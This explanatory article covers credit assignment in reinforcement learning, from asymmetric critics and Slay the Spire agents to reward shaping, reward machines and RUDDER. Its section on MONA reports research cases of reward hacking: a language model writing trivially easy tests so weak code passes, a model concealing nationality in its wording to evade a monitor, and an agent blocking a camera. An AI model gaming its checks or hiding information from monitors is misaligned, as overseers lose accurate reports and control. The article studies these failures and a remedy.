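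Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that such a critic leaves the policy gradient correct on average. The critic must receive the agent's full history h of observations and actions, and the extra signal i must depend only on the current state. Averaged over the possible signals, the informed action value then equals the ordinary one:

E[q(h, i, a) | h] = q(h, a)

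The choice of signal affects how noisy the estimates are, and a value function that uses more information is not always easier to learn. In experiments, Ebi and colleagues found that a critic given well-chosen partial signals could match or outperform one given the full state.

The proof doesn't extend to a critic that sees the hidden state without the history. The policy's actions depend on its past observations, so two histories that reach the same state can lead to different later actions, and the same state can have different values depending on the history. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) cites an earlier proof that such critics can bias the gradient.

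The proof doesn't cover AlphaDefect's critic, because the critic receives the current observation and some hidden information but not the full history. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the advantages and that they didn't measure the effect. In 359 late positions, the trained critic predicted the results of replayed fights just as well when they set its hidden inputs to zero. The hidden inputs may still have made training faster, but no experiment has tested this.

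### AlphaDefect's win rates

AlphaDefect won 62–77% of runs, depending on the character, at Ascension 10, the game's highest standard difficulty. It played on seeds it had not seen in training and took its most probable action at every decision, without search. At the same difficulty, human players of all levels together won 11–20% of the runs they uploaded to a community site. When AlphaDefect also searched ahead in the hardest fights, it won 68–80% of runs.

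These results show that a critic and mostly late rewards can be enough for a game with hundreds of decisions. It is unclear whether the two credit chains are responsible, because Chen and colleagues never isolated the effect of the two timescales. They began one training run with a single timescale and another without the critic's hidden inputs, but stopped both early and reported no results.

Changing the network's inputs had the clearest measured effect. Chen and colleagues took a partly trained network and removed the inputs that identify individual cards, relics and enemies. After further training, it won none of 1,000 test runs, while an unchanged copy won 57.3%. Removing a set of calculated consequences, such as the damage each card would do, lowered the win rate by 8.3 percentage points. Both changes affected the policy as well as the critic, so we can't tell how much of each drop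 came from the critic. But a critic can't value an early card pick if its inputs don't identify the cards in the deck.

### Restarting where runs fail

*Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) describes a second system for the same game that also used PPO, rewards for progress and practice from saved states. It had far less success, and its agents won 8% of games on average across five characters at Ascension 10.

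| | AlphaDefect | Chen and Xie |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Two chains, λ = 0.95 on each | One chain, λ = 0.99 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 0.9998 |
| Hidden inputs for the critic alone | Yes | No |
| Network parameters | About 19.5 million | 6.6 million |
| Training decisions per character | 1.3–6.7 billion | 1.0–1.8 billion |
| Game version | v0.111.0 and v0.113.1 | v0.107.1 |
| Average win rate without search, same five characters | 71% | 8% |

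The systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to credit assignment. Chen and Xie's single chain also loses little credit over one fight. With their settings, the result of a 60-decision fight reaches an earlier card pick with a weight of about 0.54, compared with 0.05 at λ = 0.95.

Chen and Xie's main contribution is a rule for choosing where training episodes start. They divide the game into twelve situations: the start of each of the three acts, and the start of a normal, elite or boss fight in each act. Half of all training episodes restart from a saved state in one of these situations, and a running count of recent losses determines how often the program chooses each one. A loss in a fight adds 0.65 to the count for that kind of fight and 0.35 to the count for the start of the act, to account for the deck-building choices made since the act began. Chen and Xie set this split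 by hand and use it to choose practice situations, not to compute the advantage of any action.

They also give an example in which counting losses misdirects practice. Suppose a run has two stages, and the agent passes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. It wins 30% of runs. It loses 40% at the first stage and 30% at the second, so the rule favors practice on the first. But raising the first probability by 0.1 would increase the win rate to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, while raising the second by 0.1 would increase it to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Practice on the second stage is therefore more valuable if both are equally easy to improve.

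Chen and Xie tested the rule in 18 short training runs at the lowest difficulty, using two characters and three random starting networks for each. With the Regent, the rule averaged a win rate of 10.6%, compared with 7.0% for both restarts spread evenly over the situations and no restarts. It beat evenly spread restarts with all three starting networks. With the Silent, its average gain over evenly spread restarts was only 0.4 percentage points, and evenly spread restarts did better in one of the three comparisons.

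The fixed split may also place blame too late. Chen and Xie replayed the whole third act twelve times for each of 125 losses to the final bosses. For 90 of those losses, none of the replays ended in a win. They conclude that the decisive errors came early, and that in many cases the deck built in the first two acts could not beat both bosses. Yet when the agent loses to a final boss, their rule assigns the 0.35 to the start of the third act, after most of the deck-building choices.

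AlphaDefect's losses look different because most of the losing decks could win, at least with perfect foresight. Chen and colleagues took 241 positions from games the Defect lost to a final boss and replayed them with new random draws. A solver that knew the draws in advance won from 79% of the positions, and AlphaDefect itself won from 41%. Five attempts to improve the Defect's deck building produced no gain.

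A deck's strength also depends on the agent playing it. Chen and Xie combined their agent with Spire Mentor, an agent that searches ahead in combat. On 400 seeds with the Regent, their combat policy won 55 games when their agent also made the non-combat decisions and 2 when Spire Mentor made them. The value of a card therefore changes as the combat policy improves.

A critic can also predict the overall chance of success well while getting the differences between actions wrong, so an accurate prediction may do little to improve decisions. Chen and Xie changed the difficulty shown to one of their networks from the highest level to the lowest, leaving everything else the same. Its predicted chance of winning rose from 0.16 to 0.80, but its preferred action changed in only 5.9% of decisions. They suggest that the network was reusing a strategy learned mostly at lower difficulties.

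### Memory when the early effect is hidden

AlphaDefect's policy needs little memory of its card picks because the deck stays visible. When a potion is unmarked, the policy needs information from earlier in the game as well as the current screen.

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers m from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation o:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

OpenAI Five used a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, whose output fed both the policy and the critic. Training teaches an LSTM what to store by tracing the effect of each stored number back through later updates. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) points out that OpenAI traced these effects through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, although the agent learned to play games of up to an hour. The memory could hold information for much longer during play,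 but training could not directly reward the network for storing something that became useful only minutes later. A critic can help because it has to predict the result at every step, and remembering the potion improves those predictions throughout the fight.

An attention-based network, such as a Transformer, keeps many past observations and combines them at each step, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. This links the end of the fight directly to the potion, as long as the potion is still within the history that the network takes as input. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this design for battles that can last more than a hundred turns and in which much of the opponent's team is hidden at first. Their policy takes the whole battle so far as input and can infer the hidden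 team from earlier moves. They trained it on about 950,000 records reconstructed from human battles, and then on games between their own agents. Without search, the best agents had an estimated 64–80% chance of beating a randomly chosen human opponent, depending on the version of the game. These win rates reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much memory contributed. The task also tests memory for facts about the opponent more than memory for the effects of the agent's own early choices.

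The critic may need more memory than the policy, as with the unmarked potion. Ni and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with the shortest possible memory never needs a longer history than its value function, which in turn never needs a longer history than the rewards and observations depend on. In a simulator, the designer can give the critic the missing mark as a hidden input during training, so that it doesn't have to remember the potion.

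Memory only lets the critic distinguish the two kinds of fight. The critic still has to learn the value of each kind from wins and losses, as it does when the mark is visible.

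## Rewarding the early choice by design

A designer who already knows that the potion helps can reward the agent for drinking it, instead of waiting for a critic to learn this. The reward then arrives one step after the choice, before the fight adds any noise, and it arrives even if the agent loses nearly every fight.

In the potion example, a bonus of 0.2 for drinking doubles the difference in expected return between drinking and skipping, from 0.2 to 0.4, and adds no noise. REINFORCE then needs about 24 episodes instead of 96 to detect the difference. AlphaDefect's rewards for floors and bosses also arrive early, but they are given for results rather than for particular choices.

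The bonus speeds up learning whether or not the designer is right about the potion. If the potion lowered the win probability by 0.1, the agent would still learn to drink it, because the bonus is worth more than the lost wins.

### How a flat bonus fails

A bonus for drinking the potion can lead to a bad policy even when the potion does help. Suppose the agent can drink as many potions as it likes before it starts the fight, and five drinks earn as much reward as a win. Without discounting, the total reward from drinking has no limit, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never fight.

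Discounting doesn't solve this. With γ = 0.99, drinking at every step forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, while the fight is worth at most 1. A fight that the agent wins with probability 0.6 after a hundred steps is worth about 0.22 at this discount. For the agent to prefer the fight, the bonus would have to be below about 0.002, which is too small for the agent to learn much from.

Agents do find such loops. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal and instead rode in circles, collecting a shaping reward on each lap. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

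### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding designed rewards to the original ones to speed learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

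F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns a reward for reaching a state with higher potential and loses that reward when it leaves, so it gains nothing by going around a loop.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the end term also vanishes in a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

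In the potion example, let Φ be 0.2 while the potion is active and 0 otherwise, including after the fight. With γ = 1, the agent receives an extra reward of 0.2 when it drinks, 0 during the fight, and −0.2 when the fight ends.

| | Drink and win | Drink and lose | Skip and win | Skip and lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the choice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward at the end | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
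| Return | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Drinking a second potion while the first is active earns nothing, because the potential doesn't change. If the first potion wears off, the agent loses 0.2 and can only earn it back by drinking again. If the designer is wrong and the potion does harm, the best policy is still not to drink it.

Φ must be 0 when the episode ends. If it stayed at 0.2 after a fight that ended with the potion active, the agent would keep the 0.2, and the shaping reward would be a flat bonus again.

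Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses another kind of bonus therefore must know the task well enough to rule this out.

### Shaping needs bootstrapping or shorter returns

The cancellation that makes shaping safe also limits what it can do. From any step t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(sₜ), which depends only on the current state and so acts as a baseline in REINFORCE. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on recovering rewards from demonstrations, proves that shaping does not change the expected gradient when full returns are used.

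The potential is 0 before the agent chooses whether to drink, so even the baseline is unchanged. REINFORCE with full returns still needs 96 episodes, because each return after drinking includes both the 0.2 at the start and the −0.2 at the end, which cancel. The flat bonus reduced this to 24 episodes only by changing the task.

Shaping moves credit earlier when the learner replaces or discounts the later part of the return. Suppose an untrained critic gives every state before the end a value of 0.5. The first temporal-difference error is then zero whether or not the agent drinks. Shaping raises it to +0.2 after drinking and leaves it at 0 after skipping. This makes the average gradient 0.05 from the first episode, the same as with a perfect critic. GAE with λ = 0.95 behaves almost the same way, because the shaping term that cancels this bonus a hundred steps later has a weight of only about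 0.006.

Shaping also makes the critic's task easier because the critic no longer has to distinguish fights that follow drinking the potion from fights that follow skipping it. The shaped value of a state is its ordinary value minus its potential, so the start of a fight is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 after drinking and 0.4 after skipping. A critic trained on full returns can learn this value even if the screen doesn't show the potion's mark. The first error then becomes 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = +0.1 after drinking and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 after skipping, which are the true advantages. The program that computes the reward still needs access to whether the potion is active.

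However, a wrong potential misleads the agent until the critic corrects it. Suppose the potion has no effect, so the agent wins half of its fights either way. A critic that receives the mark will learn that a fight is worth 0.3 after drinking and 0.5 after skipping, and the first error falls to zero in both cases. A critic that receives only the screen will learn the average, 0.4, and at λ = 0 it will keep crediting the useless potion with +0.1. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but an agent with a faulty critic may not find it.

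GAE turns out to be a form of shaping itself. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the potential is the critic's own estimate V, then the shaped reward at each step is the temporal-difference error:

r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

Summing these shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ gives the GAE formula, so an agent that uses GAE already shapes its rewards with a learned potential. A designed potential gives the agent a better starting point.

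*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) makes this precise for agents that keep a table of action values. One agent receives shaping rewards. Another receives none, but each of its action values q(s, a) starts higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, the second agent's values stay exactly Φ(s) above the first's. The shaped agent's error for an action is

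r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max q(s′, ·) − q(s, a)

Grouping each potential with the value of the same state shows that the first agent's error equals the second's, so both agents always make the same update. The extra Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing action values. For such an agent, designing a potential amounts to guessing the values in advance.

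### The ideal potential

The best guess is therefore the right answer. Let v*(s) be the optimal value function, the expected return from state s under the best possible policy. If Φ = v*, the expected shaped reward for action a is

E[r + γv*(s′)] − v*(s) = q*(s, a) − v*(s)

This is the action's advantage under the best policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward will behave optimally. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) identifies this potential as the most efficient for credit assignment.

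If the agent can't improve its play in the fight, v* is 0.6 before the choice, 0.6 after drinking and 0.4 after skipping. The shaping reward is then 0 for drinking and −0.2 for skipping. The hand-made potential gives 0.2 and 0, which differ by the same amount, so it is already ideal for this decision, but not during the fight, where v* would also rise with every good move.

A designer who knew v* everywhere would already have solved the task, so in practice designers base potentials on rough measures of progress. Ng and colleagues give methods for building them from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

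A rough potential may not help much. *Reward Machines*, the paper on automata that describe rewards, reports that shaping sped up a standard learner on small grids but lowered the performance of every method on a set of tasks with continuous movement. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), which compares kinds of shaping on a simulated running robot, points out that theory is a poor guide here because the choice of network and exploration method can keep an agent from reaching the best policy in a reasonable time, with or without shaping.

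### Reward machines

A potential has to be a function of the state, so a designer who wants to reward "drank the potion earlier" needs a state that records it. A reward machine can provide this record. The definition in *Reward Machines* has four main parts:

- a set of machine states, one of which is the starting state;
- a set of final states that end the task;
- a rule for moving between machine states when certain events happen;
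- a rule that gives the reward in each machine state.

A separate function detects events, such as "the agent picked up coffee". In one example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, while reaching it in u₀ earns nothing. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward.

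Standard algorithms can learn the task once the agent receives the machine's state along with the environment's. After every move, the agent can also work out what the machine would have done from each of its states and store the results as extra experiences, so a robot that walks to the office without coffee also learns how to get there with coffee. In one experiment, a simulated robot ran back and forth between two points and received its main reward after each full lap. By the end of training, it completed nine laps on average with the extra experiences, while a standard learner without them was no better than random even after 30 million steps.

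This trick relies on the machine's state affecting only the reward, not what happens in the environment. The coffee task meets this condition because carrying coffee doesn't change how the robot moves. But drinking the potion changes the odds of the fight, so if the learner relabeled a fight won with the potion as one fought without it, the agent would underestimate the benefit of drinking. When the potion is hidden, the machine can still serve as a memory and as the basis for a potential function, but the learner shouldn't use it to generate extra experience.

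*Reward Machines* also describes two ways to reward progress through the machine, and both have side effects. One trains a separate policy for each transition between machine states, with a bonus for completing the transition as soon as possible. These policies learn quickly, but they ignore what comes next. In the office, the robot fetches coffee from the nearest station even when using another would shorten the whole trip. The running robot arrives at each point at full speed, overshoots, and completes about six laps instead of nine.

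The other method computes a potential automatically. It treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose the next event, and calculates the value of each machine state. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9 before the coffee and 1 after it. The potentials are the negatives of these values, and 0 at the end.

Because the potential is the same for every ending, stepping on a decoration now earns 0.9 before the robot has coffee and 1 afterward. The theorem still holds, so the best policy avoids decorations, but an inexperienced agent receives a large reward for a mistake. *Reward Machines* attributes this to the rule that all endings must have equal potential. The minus sign also contributes, because with positive values, which are closer to the ideal potential, stepping on a decoration would bring a reward of −0.9 or −1, and delivering the coffee would bring a net reward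 of 0.

### Three rewards for Slay the Spire 2 fights

Many designers add rewards that don't follow the theorem and correct them when the agent misbehaves. *Reward Shaping*, a blog post from April 2026, describes this process for an agent trained on fights in Slay the Spire 2. A typical fight took 20–30 actions. The post is one developer's account of training runs that lasted an hour or two each, not a controlled experiment.

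The first version gave +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. After thousands of fights, the agent still played almost at random. The developer blames credit assignment, but sparse reward was at least as much of a problem. The agent lost about 98% of its early fights, so it rarely had a win to learn from.

The second version added a small penalty for losing health and a small reward for killing an enemy. The win rate rose to 40–50%, but fights that should have taken five or six turns lasted more than 40. Enemies attack when the player ends a turn, so the agent had learned to delay that by playing every card in its hand, including useless ones. It lost less health per turn, but harmful effects built up over the long fights until the agent lost. The win rate looked good for a while, and the developer noticed the problem only from a graph of episode length.

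The third version had three parts:

- a penalty of 2 × (damage taken / maximum health) at each step;
- a penalty of 0.01 for each turn;
- a final reward of −1 for a loss, or 1 plus the fraction of health left for a win.

The agent then won 70–85% of fights at the stage of training labeled Stage 0, and fights lasted four to eight turns.

The developer credits the turn penalty with ending the stalling, but the penalty was small. Under these rules, an agent that starts at full health, never heals and wins with a fraction h of its health left has a return of 3h − 1 before turn penalties. Each turn subtracts 0.01, as much as losing a third of 1% of maximum health, so a 40-turn fight subtracts only 0.4, equivalent to about 13% of maximum health. Since the third version also changed the damage penalty and the reward for winning, it is unclear which change mattered most.

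The third version also changes the task, because maximizing its return isn't the same as maximizing the win rate. An agent that always wins with 10% of its health left has a return of −0.7. An agent that wins 80% of its fights unharmed and loses the rest, at −3 each, averages 1.0. Training would favor the second agent, even though the first never loses. That may be reasonable in a full run, where the agent carries its remaining health into the next fight. A potential proportional to health, set to zero at the end of each fight, would have given the agent similar feedback at each step without changing the task.

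Chen and Xie combine both kinds of reward in an agent that plays full runs of the same game. They use a potential for the agent's health and add fixed rewards of 0.01 per floor, 0.02 per elite enemy, 0.1 per boss and 1 for winning the run, with a penalty of 0.1 for dying. To stop the agent from collecting rewards in a loop, they count an episode as a loss after 150 turns in one fight, 300 actions in one turn or 30 identical actions outside combat.

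They don't claim that the policy with the highest reward also wins most often, and it may not. Suppose one policy always reaches the last of 50 floors and wins 10% of its runs. Another dies on floor 15 in half of its runs but wins 15% overall. Leaving out the rewards for elites and bosses, the first policy earns about 0.51 per run and the second about 0.39.

### When early credit teaches a cheat

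If the reward is flawed, good credit assignment can make the agent's behavior worse. Suppose that before the fight begins, the agent could disable the counter that records its losses. Every later fight would then count as a win, and a method that credits early choices well would soon teach the agent to disable the counter.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are needed and neither is enough alone. Such strategies are hard to spot because each step may look harmless. Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), deliberately blocks the path by which later rewards give credit to earlier steps. The agent chooses each action to maximize only

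r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. An overseer who expects the potion to help would approve of drinking it. Disabling the counter would earn no approval unless the overseer thought it was a good idea.

The approval is a form of reward shaping. Unlike Ng and colleagues, who make sure that later rewards can overrule the designer's guess, Farquhar and colleagues prevent this, so the agent's only foresight comes from the overseer. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

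They tested this in three environments. In each, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

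In the second, the model rewrote a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. In one case it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

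In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information, so the monitor wasn't the cause. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned only one step ahead didn't learn to do this, but those with longer horizons did. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

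The approval has to come from the overseer's judgment, not from results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the episode. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries that swayed the fixed copy. This complicates credit assignment because continuing an episode from a given step is one of the main ways to score that step automatically.

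MONA also reduces performance somewhat. An ordinary agent can discover good strategies that no overseer would have predicted, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert players. A MONA agent probably wouldn't learn such a move. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended it for more capable systems whose cheating people could no longer reliably detect.

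*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines whether a learned model could replace the overseer. In the original training data, which Heath used as a starting point, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none. With perfect approval, the MONA agent completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behavior or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

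That agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. With more training, it might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

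## Learning to move the reward to the step that earned it

Designed rewards and an overseer's approval both depend on someone knowing in advance that the potion helps. The agent can also learn this from finished episodes. Reward redistribution moves a delayed reward to earlier steps while keeping the episode's total the same. The best-known version, RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2018), trains a network to predict how an episode will end and uses the change in that prediction at each step as the agent's reward.

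### How RUDDER redistributes a reward

RUDDER runs alongside an ordinary learning algorithm and repeats four steps:

1. Store finished episodes with their returns, favoring those that the predictor got most wrong or that ended unusually well or badly.
2. Train an LSTM to predict the final return G at every step, using only the states and actions so far.
3. Replace the reward at each step with the change in the prediction, gₜ − gₜ₋₁.
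4. At the end, add the remainder, G − g_T, which is the gap between the actual return and the last prediction.

In the potion example, a well-trained predictor outputs 0.5 before the choice. If the agent drinks, the prediction rises to 0.6, so drinking immediately earns a reward of 0.1. If the agent then makes a mistake that lowers its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45, it loses 0.15 at that step. The table shows the simplest case, in which the prediction stays the same throughout the fight.

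| | Drink and win | Drink and lose | Skip and win | Skip and lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward at the choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Remainder at the end | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Return | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The starting prediction counts as a reward at the beginning of the episode. If drinking or skipping the potion is the agent's first action, RUDDER adds this reward to the one for that action. The total is 0.6 for drinking and 0.4 for skipping, so the difference is still 0.2.

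Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes the predictor's training loss as

L = (g_T − G)² + c × the average of (gₜ − G)² over all steps

The last prediction has the most weight because the outcome is least uncertain at the end. The average over all steps trains the network to predict the return as early as it can. Without this average, the network's predictions could leave out the potion's effect until the fight was over.

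The predictor also needs the right input. If the potion's mark stays on the screen, the network can predict the result from the last screen without linking it to the step at which the agent drank the potion. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the differences between consecutive states. The input then shows the mark only at the step when it appears, so the network has to store that event to predict the result. They also remove the LSTM's forget gate, which erases stored information.

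### Why the best policy stays the same

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The best policy has the highest expected return, so it is the same in both. RUDDER meets a stricter condition by keeping the total reward the same in every episode. The changes in the prediction add up to g_T, and adding the remainder, G − g_T, brings the total to G.

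Redistributing the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged, however bad the predictor is. Suppose the prediction wrongly rises by 0.3 whenever the agent opens a red door. The agent receives an extra 0.3 at the door, but its later rewards, including the remainder, total 0.3 less, so opening red doors gains it nothing over the whole episode. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy through a similar cancellation.

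The guarantee assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.99, the agent that can sell its potion for 0.1 does so, because the benefit of drinking it comes too late. If RUDDER moves that benefit to the moment of drinking, the agent keeps the potion. That is the right choice without discounting, but the redistribution has changed which policy is best for a discounted agent.

### Zero expected future reward

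Return equivalence alone doesn't make learning faster, since leaving the whole reward at the end also satisfies it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore call a redistribution optimal if the rewards still to come add up to zero on average, whatever the agent has just done. The rewards in the table meet this condition. After drinking, the agent receives a remainder of 0.4 with probability 0.6 and −0.6 with probability 0.4, so the remainder averages zero.

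They prove that a redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected new reward at each step is the difference between two consecutive action values of the original task:

q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

When the reward is 1 or 0, this is the change in the probability of success. The agent no longer has to estimate a distant payoff, because it can average the rewards it receives immediately after drinking and after skipping. These averages give the same advantages as the original task.

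Under an optimal redistribution, the reward for an action depends on the previous step as well as on the current state. Suppose two fights reach the same position, one from a position with a 0.6 chance of winning and the other from one with a 0.4 chance. If the agent's next move leaves the chance at 0.5, that move earns −0.1 in the first fight and +0.1 in the second. This dependence on the previous step doesn't favor any move over another, but it adds noise. It also breaks the Markov property that temporal-difference learning relies on.

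The redistribution is also optimal for only one policy, so the predictor, like a critic, needs updating as the agent improves. An outdated predictor still preserves the best policy, but it no longer assigns all the credit to the steps that earned it.

### Where the speed comes from

If the agent adds up all the new rewards from step t to the end, most of the predictions cancel:

(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) + (gₜ₊₁ − gₜ) + … + (G − g_T) = G − gₜ₋₁

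Each sum is the original return minus the prediction made before action t. That prediction depends on the history but not on the action, so it is only a baseline. REINFORCE with these sums has the same average gradient as before and, in the potion example, still needs about 96 episodes. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for a broader class of learned rewards.

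The gain therefore comes from giving more weight to rewards close to the action than to later ones. An agent that counts only the reward at the choice gets +0.1 or −0.1, without noise from the fight. With an exact predictor, one episode is enough to estimate the gradient, as with an exact critic at λ = 0.

As with shaping, the guarantee about the best policy doesn't apply to an agent that ignores the later rewards. If the predictor wrongly credits a useless potion with 0.1, such an agent will keep drinking it.

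Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose a correction for predictors that respond too late. They train a second estimate, κ, of how much redistributed reward is still to come after each action. If the prediction rises by 0.1 only forty steps into the fight, rather than when the agent drinks, κ is 0.1 after drinking when it should be zero. Adding the change in κ to the reward at each step gives the agent 0.1 when it drinks and subtracts 0.1 when the late reward arrives, so the total doesn't change.

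### What the predictor has to learn first

The main objection to RUDDER is that it can credit the potion only after the predictor has learned that the potion matters, which is what the agent was trying to learn. That takes about 96 episodes in the plain potion example, as it does for REINFORCE or a critic trained on full returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept that their LSTM is a value function of the history so far.

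They reply that supervised learning finds the dependence faster. Like a critic trained on full returns, the LSTM predictor learns without waiting for reward information to travel back one state at a time, and it can learn from the same episodes repeatedly. Unlike the critic, it also processes the whole sequence and can be used to estimate the contribution of later events.

This matters most when the later events are visible. In the version of the potion example with random rewards at 50 steps of the fight, REINFORCE needs about 20,000 episodes to detect the potion's effect. A predictor that receives those rewards as input can learn to add each one to its prediction when it arrives. The only noise left is the uncertainty about who wins, so about 96 episodes are again enough, plus however many it takes to learn what the other events are worth. If the noise comes from hidden events, the predictor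 doesn't have this advantage.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out that consecutive predictions tend to share errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. A predictor that gives 0.8 before the potion and 0.9 after it is badly wrong about the fight but still credits drinking with 0.1. Shared errors also cancel in a critic's temporal-difference errors, although an LSTM's prediction errors may be more alike from step to step because its predictions draw on the same stored information.

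RUDDER's developers say they first tried using an LSTM as a value function, but this failed. On one test task, they found that RUDDER had already solved the problem while the LSTM's predictions were still too inaccurate to use as values. They didn't publish that comparison.

### RUDDER's results

The clearest test is the task in which the first action determines a bonus and random later events change the final reward. The table gives the number of episodes needed to solve it, averaged over 100 runs.

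| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Full returns | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,500 | 11,000 | 66,000 |
| 20 | 3,800 | 23,000 | 172,000 |
| 35 | 3,900 | 50,000 | 383,000 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly grew with the delay. But the task suits RUDDER well, because the final reward is a fixed function of the states the agent passes through. Its LSTM can therefore learn exactly how much each random event contributed, which it couldn't do for a fight decided partly by chance events it couldn't observe.

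In a task called Trace-Back, only the first two of 20 moves matter. Moving up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 immediately. RUDDER solved the task in about 1,100 episodes, compared with about 187,000 for temporal-difference learning and about 36,000 for the best form of reward shaping, even though the shaping potential came from RUDDER's predictor. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left learning from full returns out of the comparison, though they acknowledge that it solves this task very fast.

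In the remaining main task, an agent has to defuse a bomb and then run away, although running away immediately brings quicker rewards. RUDDER was the fastest method at every delay, but according to the appendix it used the optimal redistribution, so its result doesn't include the time needed to learn the predictor.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to PPO and trained both versions on 52 Atari games, with three runs of 200 million frames per game. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23, which is close to an even split. RUDDER did much better in four games that they selected because high scores depend on delayed rewards:

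| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
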